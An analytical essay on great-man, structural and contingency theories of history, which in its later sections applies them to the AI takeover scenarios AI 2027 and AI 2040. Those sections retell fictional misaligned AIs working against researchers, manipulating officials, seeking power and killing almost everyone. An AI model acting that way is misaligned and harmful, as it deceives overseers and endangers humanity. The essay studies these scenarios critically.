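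Land's image is no more testable than anything in Tolstoy, but Collison's example is better than the invasion of Russia because the mechanism is clear. Race pressure, the incentive to keep developing AI quickly because a rival would gain from any pause, can keep a company racing even if everyone in charge would rather stop. Tolstoy gave no explanation this definite for why the French went east. The success of the Kutuzovs, however, is weak evidence that nobody could have changed the direction, because people who go along with a trend usually do well whether or not someone else could have turned it. A race between a few large companies is closer to Plekhanov's kind of argument than to Tolstoy's sum of infinitely small wills, because if one company dropped out, the others would carry on.

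### Plekhanov and Napoleon's substitutes

Plekhanov, one of the founders of Russian Marxism, conceded far more to individuals than Tolstoy did. His *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898) takes two examples from the Seven Years' War. In August 1761, a few months before Empress Elizabeth died, Russian and Austrian troops had Frederick the Great surrounded in Silesia. The Russian general, Buturlin, faced him for twenty days and then marched most of his army away. Plekhanov thought a more resolute man might have changed the history of Prussia. In the French army, the incompetent Prince de Soubise kept his command because Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, protected him. France lost the war and its best colonies, and its economy developed differently as a result.

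Plekhanov accepted all of this and asked how one woman's favour could matter so much. If the king's cook had had the weakness for women instead of the king, it would have had no historical importance. After Soubise's defeat at Rossbach, Pompadour received threatening letters every day and could not sleep, but she went on protecting him, because French society had no means of making her stop. He concluded that the way a society is organised determines whose character counts and for how much. This is the structuralist reply to Byman and Pollack, though Plekhanov made it a century before they wrote.

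He then argued that individuals can change the particular features of events but not the general trend, which depends in the end on the productive forces, meaning the tools, skills and labour by which a society makes its living. By 1789, in his view, France's economy had outgrown its political institutions, and no accident could remove the need for new ones. He thought that if the moderate leader Mirabeau had not died in 1791, the supporters of a constitutional monarchy would have held out longer but still lost. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, he argued, Robespierre's party would still have lost power, though in a different month.

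Plekhanov's most detailed case is Napoleon. He argues that if a bullet had killed Napoleon at the battle of Arcole in 1796, other French generals would still have won the war in Italy, though less brilliantly, because they had the best soldiers in Europe. By 1799 the propertied classes wanted order, and the politician Sieyès was looking for a "good sword" to restore it. The first choice was Barthélemy Joubert, whom Plekhanov confuses with another general, Jourdan. After Joubert died in battle at Novi that August, other names came up before Napoleon's, among them Moreau, Macdonald and Bernadotte.

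Plekhanov thought an optical illusion makes Napoleon seem irreplaceable. Once Napoleon had taken power, nobody else could, so his rivals never showed what they would have done with it. Observers then credit him personally with the power that French society would have given to whoever held the post. Plekhanov listed men whom the Revolution turned into famous commanders. In 1789 Ney, Murat and Soult were non-commissioned officers, Lannes was a dyer, Brune was a typesetter, Augereau taught fencing and Gouvion Saint-Cyr was an actor. Plekhanov argued that if the old order had survived, nobody would have suspected their military talent.

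The illusion is real, but it cannot show that substitutes existed, because a leader with no possible replacement would look the same as one with many hidden rivals. Plekhanov's list of names is the evidence that they existed. Greenstein would have called these people available actors, and their number matters. Suppose each rival general independently had a 30 per cent chance of being able to do the job. With one rival, there is a 70 per cent chance that no rival could do it. With ten, the chance is under 3 per cent.

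Plekhanov used the same reasoning about art. He thought that if Raphael, Michelangelo and Leonardo had all died in infancy, Italian painting would have been less perfect but would have developed in the same direction. He borrowed evidence from Stendhal, who had noticed that a man born in 1477 could have been alive at the same time as nearly all the great Italian painters. This counts against James, because if genius were purely an accident of birth, great painters should be spread more evenly across the centuries. Individuals may still explain part of the cluster, because pupils gather round a master, and a society that trains hundreds of good painters may never produce a second Michelangelo.

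The weak point in Plekhanov's argument is his distinction between the features of events and their general trend. He admitted that another general might have been more peaceful than Napoleon and might not have roused all Europe against him. The Bourbon kings might then never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have taken the throne in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov counted these as differences of detail because the bourgeoisie, the property-owning middle class, would have ended up in power all the same. By that standard, the invasion of Russia and the deaths it caused were also details, which may be harder to accept in a history of war than in a history of property. Plekhanov and Tolstoy, usually grouped together, therefore disagree about 1812. Tolstoy thought the French would have gone east whoever commanded them, while on Plekhanov's account they might well have stayed at home.

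### Braudel's three speeds of time

Plekhanov quoted, with some impatience, his contemporary the French historian Gabriel Monod, who compared most famous events to waves that catch the light and break on the sand while the tide moves steadily beneath them. Half a century later, Fernand Braudel organised *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949) around a similar idea. He wrote much of the book from memory as a prisoner of war in Germany.

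Fernand Braudel's *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* tells the history of the sixteenth-century Mediterranean three times, each on a different timescale. The first part covers mountains, coasts, climate and sea routes, and the ways of life they supported, which hardly changed over centuries. The second describes economies, populations, states and civilisations, which rise and decline over decades or generations. Battles, treaties and the decisions of Philip II of Spain come last. Braudel thought this history of events was the most exciting but also the most superficial, a disturbance on the surface of slower movements.

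In Braudel's argument, Philip II could be irreplaceable and still have little control over things that change more slowly than a reign. A letter from Spain took weeks to reach Venice. Philip could pay for a faster courier, but he still had to govern his empire with news that was always old, as any other king would have.

The battle of Lepanto illustrates Braudel's argument. In October 1571 a Spanish, Venetian and papal fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman navy in a few hours. The Ottomans had the timber, money and shipyards to build a new fleet by the following summer. Venice made peace in 1573 and gave up Cyprus, and in 1574 the Ottomans captured Tunis. The territorial changes after the battle therefore favored the side that had lost it. Braudel regarded events as surface disturbances, but he believed that this one had a considerable effect, because it freed the Christian powers from a long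 sense of inferiority.

Bernard Bailyn, an American historian, complained in 1951 that the parts of the book do not connect. A reader learns a great deal about mountains and about Philip, but much less about how the mountains affected Philip. The objection is serious because a historian who sets three histories side by side has not yet shown that the slowest one governs the others. Plekhanov had already made a related point against Monod. He argued that slow economic change every so often leaves a society with institutions it must replace quickly, and that this never happens "by itself". People have to replace them, so fast decisions are part of how slow change takes place.

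Fast events can also change what Braudel considered the deepest and slowest level of history. Within about a century of Columbus's first voyage in 1492, European diseases and conquest had killed most of the people of the Americas, and forest had grown back over many of their fields. Braudel's followers could fairly answer that the voyage resulted from centuries of growth in European shipping and trade. But the long-term patterns Braudel described can absorb a shock only if the society survives it, as the Ottoman Empire survived its defeat at Lepanto. The Aztec Empire did not survive the arrival of the Spanish, so for its people the conquest never became a superficial event in a longer history.

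### Berlin against inevitability

Berlin returned to these questions in his 1953 lecture on historical inevitability, this time attacking nearly everyone who had explained history by large forces, from Hegel and Marx to Tolstoy. Larsen sets out the argument in *John Plamenatz on 'Historical Inevitability'*. Berlin held that evidence could neither support nor refute such theories, because they express a metaphysical attitude. He also held that they abolish individual responsibility and that people believe them for that reason, and he called determinism "one of the great alibis".

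The complaint about evidence is the most serious, and Plekhanov's own life illustrates it. He had written that no great man can impose social relations for which the productive forces are not ready. In 1917 he came home from exile, judged Russia too backward for socialism and dismissed Lenin's April programme as raving. Lenin's party took power that autumn. The state it founded collapsed in 1991, and an admirer could say that this proved Plekhanov right, 74 years later. If a trend can take that long to show, it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against it. For a structural theory to be testable, its supporters have to say in advance what outcome they expect, and by when.

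Berlin's moral argument is weaker. It would be unwelcome if determinism made praise and blame impossible, but that would not make determinism false. Structuralism also doesn't remove responsibility in the way he feared, because a general is still responsible for what he did even if any other general would have done the same.

Berlin's account of people's motives did not convince John Plamenatz, a fellow political theorist at Oxford. In comments sent to Berlin in 1955, Plamenatz pointed out that determinism attracts the brave and self-reliant as well as people who want an excuse. He thought that Calvinists, who believed God had settled everyone's fate in advance, had supported freedom more than the Catholic Church had. Isaac Deutscher, reviewing the published lecture, admired Berlin's eloquence but protested that he condemned other people's generalisations while lumping together scores of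 different thinkers himself.

Plekhanov had made the same point before Plamenatz, using arithmetic. Suppose that an event will happen once a set of circumstances, S, is in place. A man who wants the event hears that it is inevitable and stops working for it. But his work, a, was part of S, so the total is now only S − a. Unless somebody else makes up the difference, the event will come later, less completely or not at all. The philosopher Shaw finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. Calling an event inevitable includes predicting that enough people will keep working for it. Plekhanov also expected some opponents to lose heart when they heard that they could not win, which would make the event more likely, and others to fight with the energy of despair.

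## The case that chance events change the course of history

Plekhanov imagined a brick killing Robespierre and a bullet killing Napoleon, and concluded that neither death would have changed the main result. Defenders of contingency think historians cannot take this for granted. They agree with great-man theorists that a small event can redirect history, but they think the event can be a fever or a treaty clause and need not involve anyone remarkable.

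### Bury's colliding chains

The usual example is Cleopatra's nose. Blaise Pascal wrote in the seventeenth century that if it had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have changed. *Understanding History* explains that he meant her beauty, which tempted Mark Antony into ventures that ruined them both and affected the form of the Roman Empire.

In his 1916 essay "Cleopatra's Nose," the Irish historian J. B. Bury used "chance" to mean the collision of two independent chains of causes. In October 1920, for example, King Alexander of Greece died after a monkey bit him. One chain of causes brought the monkey and the king together, and another had brought Greece into conflict with Turkey. Someone who understood Greek foreign policy perfectly would still not have foreseen the bite. Winston Churchill blamed the bite for a quarter of a million deaths, because Alexander's exiled father returned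 to the throne and Greece then suffered a disastrous defeat.

Bury later explained the fall of the Western Roman Empire as a series of misfortunes that no general cause had made inevitable. Events in Asia unrelated to Rome sent the Huns westward, and the Huns drove the Goths across the Danube. The emperor Valens attacked the Goths at Adrianople in 378 without waiting for reinforcements, and died there with much of his army. Theodosius restored order but died in 395, still in his forties, leaving the West to his ten-year-old son.

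A structuralist will ask why Rome could not recover, since it had survived terrible luck in the third century, including the Persians' capture of an emperor. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that if a single battle ruins a state, some general cause must have already made the state that weak. He was right that weakness has causes, but a weak state that happens to win the battle may last long enough to become strong again.

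### Carr's reply

The British historian E. H. Carr (1961) gave the best-known reply to Bury in *What Is History?* Carr conceded that accidents such as the monkey bite and Lenin's early death had changed the course of history. He rejected Marx's suggestion that accidents only speed events up or slow them down, and that they offset one another.

Carr was right to reject the idea that accidents in history cancel out. Suppose a man tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to step left or right. The shares of left and right steps will each approach one half, but his average distance from his starting point will grow, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. Accidents cancel out only if something pushes events back toward their earlier course.

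Carr himself objected that accidents do not help explain other cases. In his example, Jones drives home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with defective brakes. At a blind corner he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. An inquiry could reasonably blame the drink, the brakes or the corner, because changing any of these would prevent other deaths. Robinson would also have lived if he had not smoked, but nobody can make roads safer by discouraging smoking. Carr concluded that historians should look for causes that apply to other times and places, and set accidents aside because they "teach no lessons".

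William James had used a similar test against Spencer when he recommended putting ashes on an icy doorstep instead of worrying about a dinner for thirteen. James used it to defend individuals as causes, while Carr used it to exclude accidents. Whether a cause generalises often depends on how one describes it. Wanting cigarettes does not generally lead to road deaths, but if the only shop is across the road from the houses, people on errands will keep crossing at the blind corner, and a planner would want to know that. Monkey bites do not generally lead to disaster either, but kings quite often die unexpectedly, and historians can ask which policies depend on one person staying alive, as Russia's war against Prussia did in 1762.

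Carr's rule also concerns what historians should write about, and he had already admitted that accidents changed what happened. *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* defends him for selecting causes with the future in mind. That is a sensible way to look for lessons, but a forecaster who leaves out accidents because they are unforeseeable will be too sure of the result.

Carr suspected that theories of chance appeal to losers, just as students with third-class degrees like to call examinations a lottery. He noticed that people still asked whether the Russian Revolution had been inevitable, while nobody asked this about the Norman Conquest. He admitted that explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Winners may also like to think that they were bound to win.

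### Contingency as a matter of degree

Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* measures contingency by sensitivity to initial conditions, which lets historians study how accidents matter without listing every possible accident. Her later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. A historian of Greece in 1920 can therefore ask how many small changes, besides the absence of the monkey, would have led to a different result.

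James's raindrops are a simple example. On the crest of the Rocky Mountains, a pebble can determine whether a raindrop reaches the Pacific or the Atlantic, but a hundred miles down the western slope, no pebble will send it to the Atlantic. Gravity works the same way in both places, but the drop's destination is much more sensitive to small obstacles at the crest.

Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and concludes that it belongs to historical explanations and not to history itself. He begins with the claim that the First World War was inevitable. If a general European war broke out by 1920 in 70 of 100 histories that differed from the real one only in small ways at the start of 1914, the war would be fairly necessary. If it began in the same week as the real war in only 5 of them, its date would be highly contingent. *The Logic of Critical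 Event Analysis* similarly defines probability as a share of possible worlds.

This makes the dispute a matter of degree. A structuralist might think war comes in 90 of the 100 histories, a defender of contingency might say 40, and evidence could persuade either to change their number. Nobody can observe these imagined histories, but historians can examine moments such as the July crisis of 1914, and researchers can run simulated crises many times.

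The two sides must also agree on which changes count as small. If one considers only changes in the last week before a war and the other goes back ten years, they may give very different numbers without disagreeing about any fact.

### Critical junctures

History can be more sensitive to chance events at some times than at others. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful people have more options. Their choices then set off a process that is hard to reverse.

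The economist Brian Arthur described an island where cars arrive before any rule about which side to drive on. Once slightly more drivers happen to keep to one side, others have reason to join them, until everyone does. A dog running into the road could determine which side they settle on. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe politicians often made the choice. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of the continent. They therefore look for the decisions of a few powerful people more than for many tiny accidents.

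Proponents' main example is Germany in January 1933, as Henry Turner described it in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*. Turner thought a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but that a military government was still a real alternative to Hitler. The Nazis had been losing votes, and many officers disliked Hitler. The outcome depended on about a dozen men, including the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who wanted revenge on his successor and helped persuade President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Papen was neither a great man nor the representative of an irresistible force. But impersonal causes had ruled out democracy before he and the others made their choice.

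Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. Temporal leverage compares how long its effects took to unfold with how long the juncture itself lasted. The probability jump is the increase in the chance of the outcome, which counts for more if the outcome ends up close to certain. They suggest combining the two in a score:

score = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time between its end and the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps events from scoring highly merely because they are distant.

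Capoccia and Kelemen compare January 1933 with the twelve years of Nazi rule, a ratio of 144 to 1. Suppose the chance of a lasting Nazi dictatorship rose that month from 20 to 80 per cent. The probability part of the score is 0.6 ÷ 1.22, or about 0.49. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 144, which is 4.97, gives a score of about 2.4. If the same rise had taken ten years, the score would be only 0.09. If the chance had risen from 90 to 95 per cent in that month, the score would be 0.24.

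Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to comparing rival claims and do not expect historians to calculate such scores. It is useful for comparison, but the probabilities are still a historian's guesses. The score also depends on the choice of dates. If the outcome is Hitler's complete control of the state, which he had by August 1934, T₂ is about 18 months and the score falls from 2.4 to 1.4.

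Their other example is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which came into force in 1958 and let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. An obscure, low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. National judges found the Court a useful ally, and litigants used European law in disputes in their own countries. The resulting flow of cases helped the Court turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution.

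In 1963 and 1964 the Court ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that it overrode national law. Capoccia and Kelemen consider these rulings much less critical than Article 177. The Court had a constant interest in extending its power and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later. In Greenstein's terms, the rulings were probably dispensable actions, while the official's suggestion was not. But even the suggestion may have been easier to replace than this implies, because the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community already included a similar but narrower procedure.

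A slow build-up can look like a critical juncture. If snow collects on a roof all winter, someone could keep the roof from collapsing by clearing the snow on the last night, but clearing it in any earlier week would also have worked. The last night is a tipping point, but choices made then are not unusually powerful.

Capoccia and Kelemen also count a crisis as a critical juncture if it ends with the old order restored, provided that change was a real possibility. Collier and Munck, in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, count only those that leave a lasting change. Their definition makes junctures easier to identify, but it leaves out near misses. A historian who looks only at the European democracies that collapsed between the world wars may conclude that a severe crisis dooms a democracy. Capoccia also studied democracies that survived such crises, and found that their leaders'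 decisions were important to their survival.

### Ferguson and Evans on what-if history

Any claim about a near miss is a counterfactual, and Carr dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game. Ferguson (1997) defended them in his introduction to *Virtual History*, a collection of essays on questions such as what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the First World War. He argued that people learn from their decisions by comparing what they did with what they might have done. Sunstein (2016) goes further in *Historical Explanations Always Involve Counterfactual History*, arguing that historians imply a different history whenever they name a cause. Carr himself did this when he named defective brakes as a cause of Robinson's death, which implies that Robinson would have lived had the brakes worked.

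Ferguson complained that contributors to earlier what-if books relied on hindsight, undid events they regretted, and attributed enormous consequences to trivial causes for comic effect. He preferred more sober versions, such as the suggestion that war with Turkey might not have broken out if King Alexander had not died. But the war had already begun by then, since Greek troops landed at Smyrna in May 1919, seventeen months before his death. His death may still have affected how the war went.

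Counterfactuals can support structuralists too. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that without railways, the United States' national product in 1890 would have been only slightly smaller. Ferguson called this anachronistic, because Americans were arguing about where to build railways, not whether to build them. He also recognised that Fogel was testing how much railways contributed to growth, and for that purpose the debates of the time hardly matter.

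To avoid such anachronism, Ferguson proposed that historians consider only alternatives that surviving documents show people at the time had considered. He also appealed to chaos theory, the study of systems that follow fixed laws but are so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody can predict them for long. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because Ferguson's rule allows historians to discuss a plan that a cabinet rejected but not an accident that nobody expected, and in a chaotic system such accidents can matter as much as plans.

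Imagining a different past does not show that history is chaotic. Meteorologists can run a model twice from almost the same starting point and watch the results diverge, but historians cannot do this with 1914. *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) defends counterfactuals on the more modest ground that they help historians weigh causes. This use does not depend on whether small changes grow or fade.

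Richard Evans, a British historian of Germany, attacked counterfactual history in his book *Altered Pasts*. He thought much of it was wishful thinking, often by conservatives, and that it took historians back to a narrow concern with statesmen and generals. He also objected that writers who insist history is open-ended change one event and then trace its consequences for decades, as if no further accident could interfere.

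Evans is right about long chains, because if each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about an 11 per cent chance. Stories about the future face the same difficulty, and Ferguson himself compared such forecasts to astrology and tarot cards long before his 2026 paper on AI. Evans's objection is much weaker against claims about the next step or two. Historians can use cabinet papers to judge whether Britain might have stayed out of the war in August 1914, even if they cannot say what Europe would then have looked like in 1950.

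### How experts judge near misses

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics judge claims that history nearly went another way. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain particular events, such as a rule that nuclear weapons deter states from going to war with each other. Experts who believed strongly in a covering law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject these claims. The law may still be true, but an expert who uses it to dismiss every near miss cannot also count the absence of near misses as evidence for it.

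Tetlock and Lebow then tested whether how they asked the question changed the answer. In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they asked experts how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in the crisis. When the experts judged all the violent endings together, the two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 100 per cent. Tetlock and Lebow also split the violent endings into six narrower kinds, which differed, for instance, in whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean or involved nuclear weapons. The estimates for the six kinds added up to much more than the estimate for violence as a whole, and the total including peace rose well above 100 per cent.

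Suppose an expert puts the chance of peace at 80 per cent and the chance of violence at 20. When asked about six kinds of violence separately, the expert gives each one 7 per cent, which seems modest. But these add up to 42 per cent, bringing the total with peace to 122. At least one of the estimates must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the total. The expert may have overestimated the six scenarios because they were easy to picture, or may have overlooked some of them when thinking about violence in general.

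Structuralists who rely on a general law are more likely to overlook ways events could have gone differently, while people who imagine alternatives in detail are more likely to give too many of them too much weight. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why events turned out as they did and how they might have turned out otherwise, and then reconciling the answers. Scaling the expert's probabilities down so that they total 100 per cent would make peace 66 per cent likely and violence 34 per cent. This would remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't show that 34 per cent is closer to the truth than 20.

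## What AI takeover scenarios assume about who decides

People who write AI takeover scenarios go into far more detail than the experts in Tetlock and Lebow's experiment did, so a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it is. The detail is also useful, because to write that one event led to another, the writers had to decide what caused what, and readers can check whether the writers chose individuals, impersonal forces or luck.

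*AI 2027* looks like a story about decisions because its two endings branch from a vote. It does not offer a theory of history, but one can read it as combining all three older positions. Until October 2027, impersonal forces push nearly everyone the same way. The vote is contingent. After it, an AI takes the role that Carlyle and Hook gave to exceptional people. This reading fits the hopeful ending less well than the disastrous one, and even for the disastrous ending it needs some correction.

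### The race before the vote

In "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both its American rivals and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Each system helps to build the next, so a small lead can quickly become a large one.

Several people in AI 2027 have doubts about the race but take part anyway. China's General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. In mid-2026 the hawks in his party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race, and he commits to "the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid". In August 2027 the American President wonders whether the AIs are on his side, but his administration believes it will lose catastrophically to China unless it keeps going.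 A month later, OpenBrain's safety team asks to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The General Secretary's doubts make race pressure easier to see, because an enthusiast would have raced without it. In Greenstein's terms, he is a dispensable actor, since a leader who loved software would have made the same commitment sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented him, so his change of mind shows what they believe about leaders and is not evidence of how real leaders behave.

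AI 2027 also gives a reason why the people close to the decisions would resemble each other. In May 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department begins requiring security clearances for everyone working on its models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because they might leak secrets. After that, everyone at OpenBrain whom Greenstein would call an available actor has passed the same screening.

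The committee's choice depends on two events that might not have happened, so race pressure does not explain everything before the vote. First, OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 seems to be working against them, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would have noticed. Then a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the outcry helps push the government to create the committee. If each event had an even chance and neither affected the other, both would happen only a quarter of the time. The White House is already nervous and might have stepped in without the leak, but OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week, so even a short delay could have mattered.

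The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense protests by employees. This fits Tolstoy's view of history, since a powerful official gives way to a crowd of unnamed people. But the employees use their power to keep one man in his job, which suggests that they think it matters who runs the company.

### Two votes of 6–4

The worried researchers tell the committee that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while work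 continued at almost full speed.

In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes some quick fixes. In the hopeful ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. *AI 2027* attributes the second vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears. But the public is already angry before the story divides, and the members have heard the same evidence in both versions. The outcome is therefore highly contingent by Ben-Menahem's definition, because almost identical starting points lead to survival and extinction.

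The 6–4 vote is weaker evidence than it looks that the decision could have gone the other way. If each of the ten members independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting to continue, the committee would have a majority for continuing about 63 per cent of the time, a majority for slowing down about 17 per cent of the time, and a tie otherwise. But if six members would always vote to continue, because their careers depend on the company, and four would always vote to slow down, every vote would be 6–4. Kokotajlo and colleagues put several government employees on the committee alongside the company's leaders, but do not say how each member voted or whether anyone hesitated.

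Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the disaster ending by asking what seemed most plausible, but for the second ending they asked what would most likely have left humans in control. They were therefore looking for the best route to a good outcome, and even the best route may be very unlikely. The matching votes do not mean that the two endings are equally probable. Kokotajlo and colleagues also explored many other branches while writing, and they could have divided the story at the leak or at the attempt to replace the chief executive.

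### What the vote leaves undecided

The race continues after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is much easier to understand, but it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up.

OpenBrain recovers because the President has used the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent suspects that its own AI has the same fault as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails.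 The contrast favours a structural explanation, because both companies have reason to worry but only the one with spare computing power is able to act on it.

The old pressures soon return. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but their governments do nothing. In February 2028 the President rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". In April some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence, but are refused because DeepCent is close behind.

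Humanity survives because the researchers have an aligned AI by January 2028, only three months after the vote. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo scorns the idea that anyone could solve the whole alignment problem in three months, and says it would probably take more than a year. If he is right, the vote may well have been a dispensable action, because humans would probably have lost control whichever way it went.

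The disastrous ending contains another decision that could have mattered as much. In November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when they are winning, and he agrees to continue the race.

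Race pressure explains this nod less well than the earlier decisions, because here the rival was also asking to pause. The President might have doubted that China would keep its word, though he never says so. All three of Byman and Pollack's conditions also hold, since he has great power, the pressures on him conflict, and events are moving very fast. Another president might well have opened talks. If so, this is the part of *AI 2027* where one person's character could matter most, although the President, like Peter III of Russia, is not a great man. The story doesn't branch here, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe what a treaty would have achieved.

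In the hopeful ending, people's choices still matter long after the vote, so the idea that the AI then becomes the main actor applies only partly. Some members of the committee, which now includes executives from several companies, fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. They hold back, partly because they fear that their allies would betray them. Enough members vote to keep the 2028 presidential election fair. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually gives up its power, and consider both outcomes plausible.

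### Whether the AI is the great man

In the disastrous ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and convinces the American military that China is building dangerous new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace agreement that would replace them both with a new AI. The two governments accept, and in 2030 the new AI kills almost everyone. Officials keep their posts and continue to meet until the end, but the AIs' plans determine what happens.

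Agent-5 fits Hook's description of an event-making person because it creates the fear of war and then offers the settlement. In the hopeful ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the AI Safer-4 with Bismarck, one of the standard great men, describing it as "much better than Bismarck at politics".

AI 2027 weakens the comparison in an appendix on persuasion, which says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If an ordinary lobbyist could have won the same trust, then Agent-5's political success was only eventful by Hook's test. Much of that success does come from Agent-5's position. China is close behind, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it, and important people already want to believe it is safe. Agent-5's exceptional ability matters more when it designs weapons and factories that no human could.

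Agent-5 may not be hard to replace either. DeepCent's AI recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would itself do given the chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the many copies of Agent-4 seek power as a group because influence helps with almost any goal, and because organisations that do not seek it tend to lose to those that do. They say the same of companies and bureaucracies, and their reasons would apply to other AIs too.

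Herbert Spencer argued that a society must make the great man before he can remake it. Similarly, in AI 2027, the AI race has to produce Agent-5 before Agent-5 can remake society, and a slightly different race would probably have produced something similar. A structuralist can therefore explain much of the takeover, as well as the race that led to it. The final stages still require exceptional ability, but not a particular individual, since any misaligned superintelligence in the same position would have tried to do much the same.

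The human characters do not fit great-man theory well either. They have titles instead of names, and the reader learns very little about their talents, which a great-man theorist would use to explain events. *AI 2027* does let a few people's decisions determine the fate of humanity, so it is partly fair to call it great-man history. But it never suggests that those people are exceptional, or that others in their posts would have decided differently.

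Tact may explain some of this, since Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. But leaving out names still affects the forecast. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's scenario of closely matched companies pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently, so the forecast should depend on which is ahead. When the leading company is invented, it is hard even to ask whether it matters which company leads.

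### A wise president by assumption

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, depends much more openly on good decisions. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of the new scenario, says that America in the scenario is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices. Other countries behave as they normally would, and try to thwart America when they have an incentive to. The scenario can assume a wise America because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is not predicting that the patient will stop, and a plan for a president has to describe what happens if the president follows it.

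The writers are much less hopeful in their forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it happened. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone will solve the main problems in time. His forecast relies more on the pressure of the race than on the individual choice he appeals to when he gives advice.

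Plan A is meant to be plausible enough to aim for, so its causes should make sense. In Alexander's account, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it has lost control, and a wise president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Incentives are enough to explain China's decision, but the American decision also requires wisdom, because the United States would be giving up its lead.

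A wise president might also have less power than the plan requires. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States is not "a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts can hear challenges, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. This structuralist objection is strong because Byman and Pollack expected individuals to matter most where power is concentrated. In *AI 2027* the President could merge the companies' computing power partly because their leaders had agreed to cooperate.

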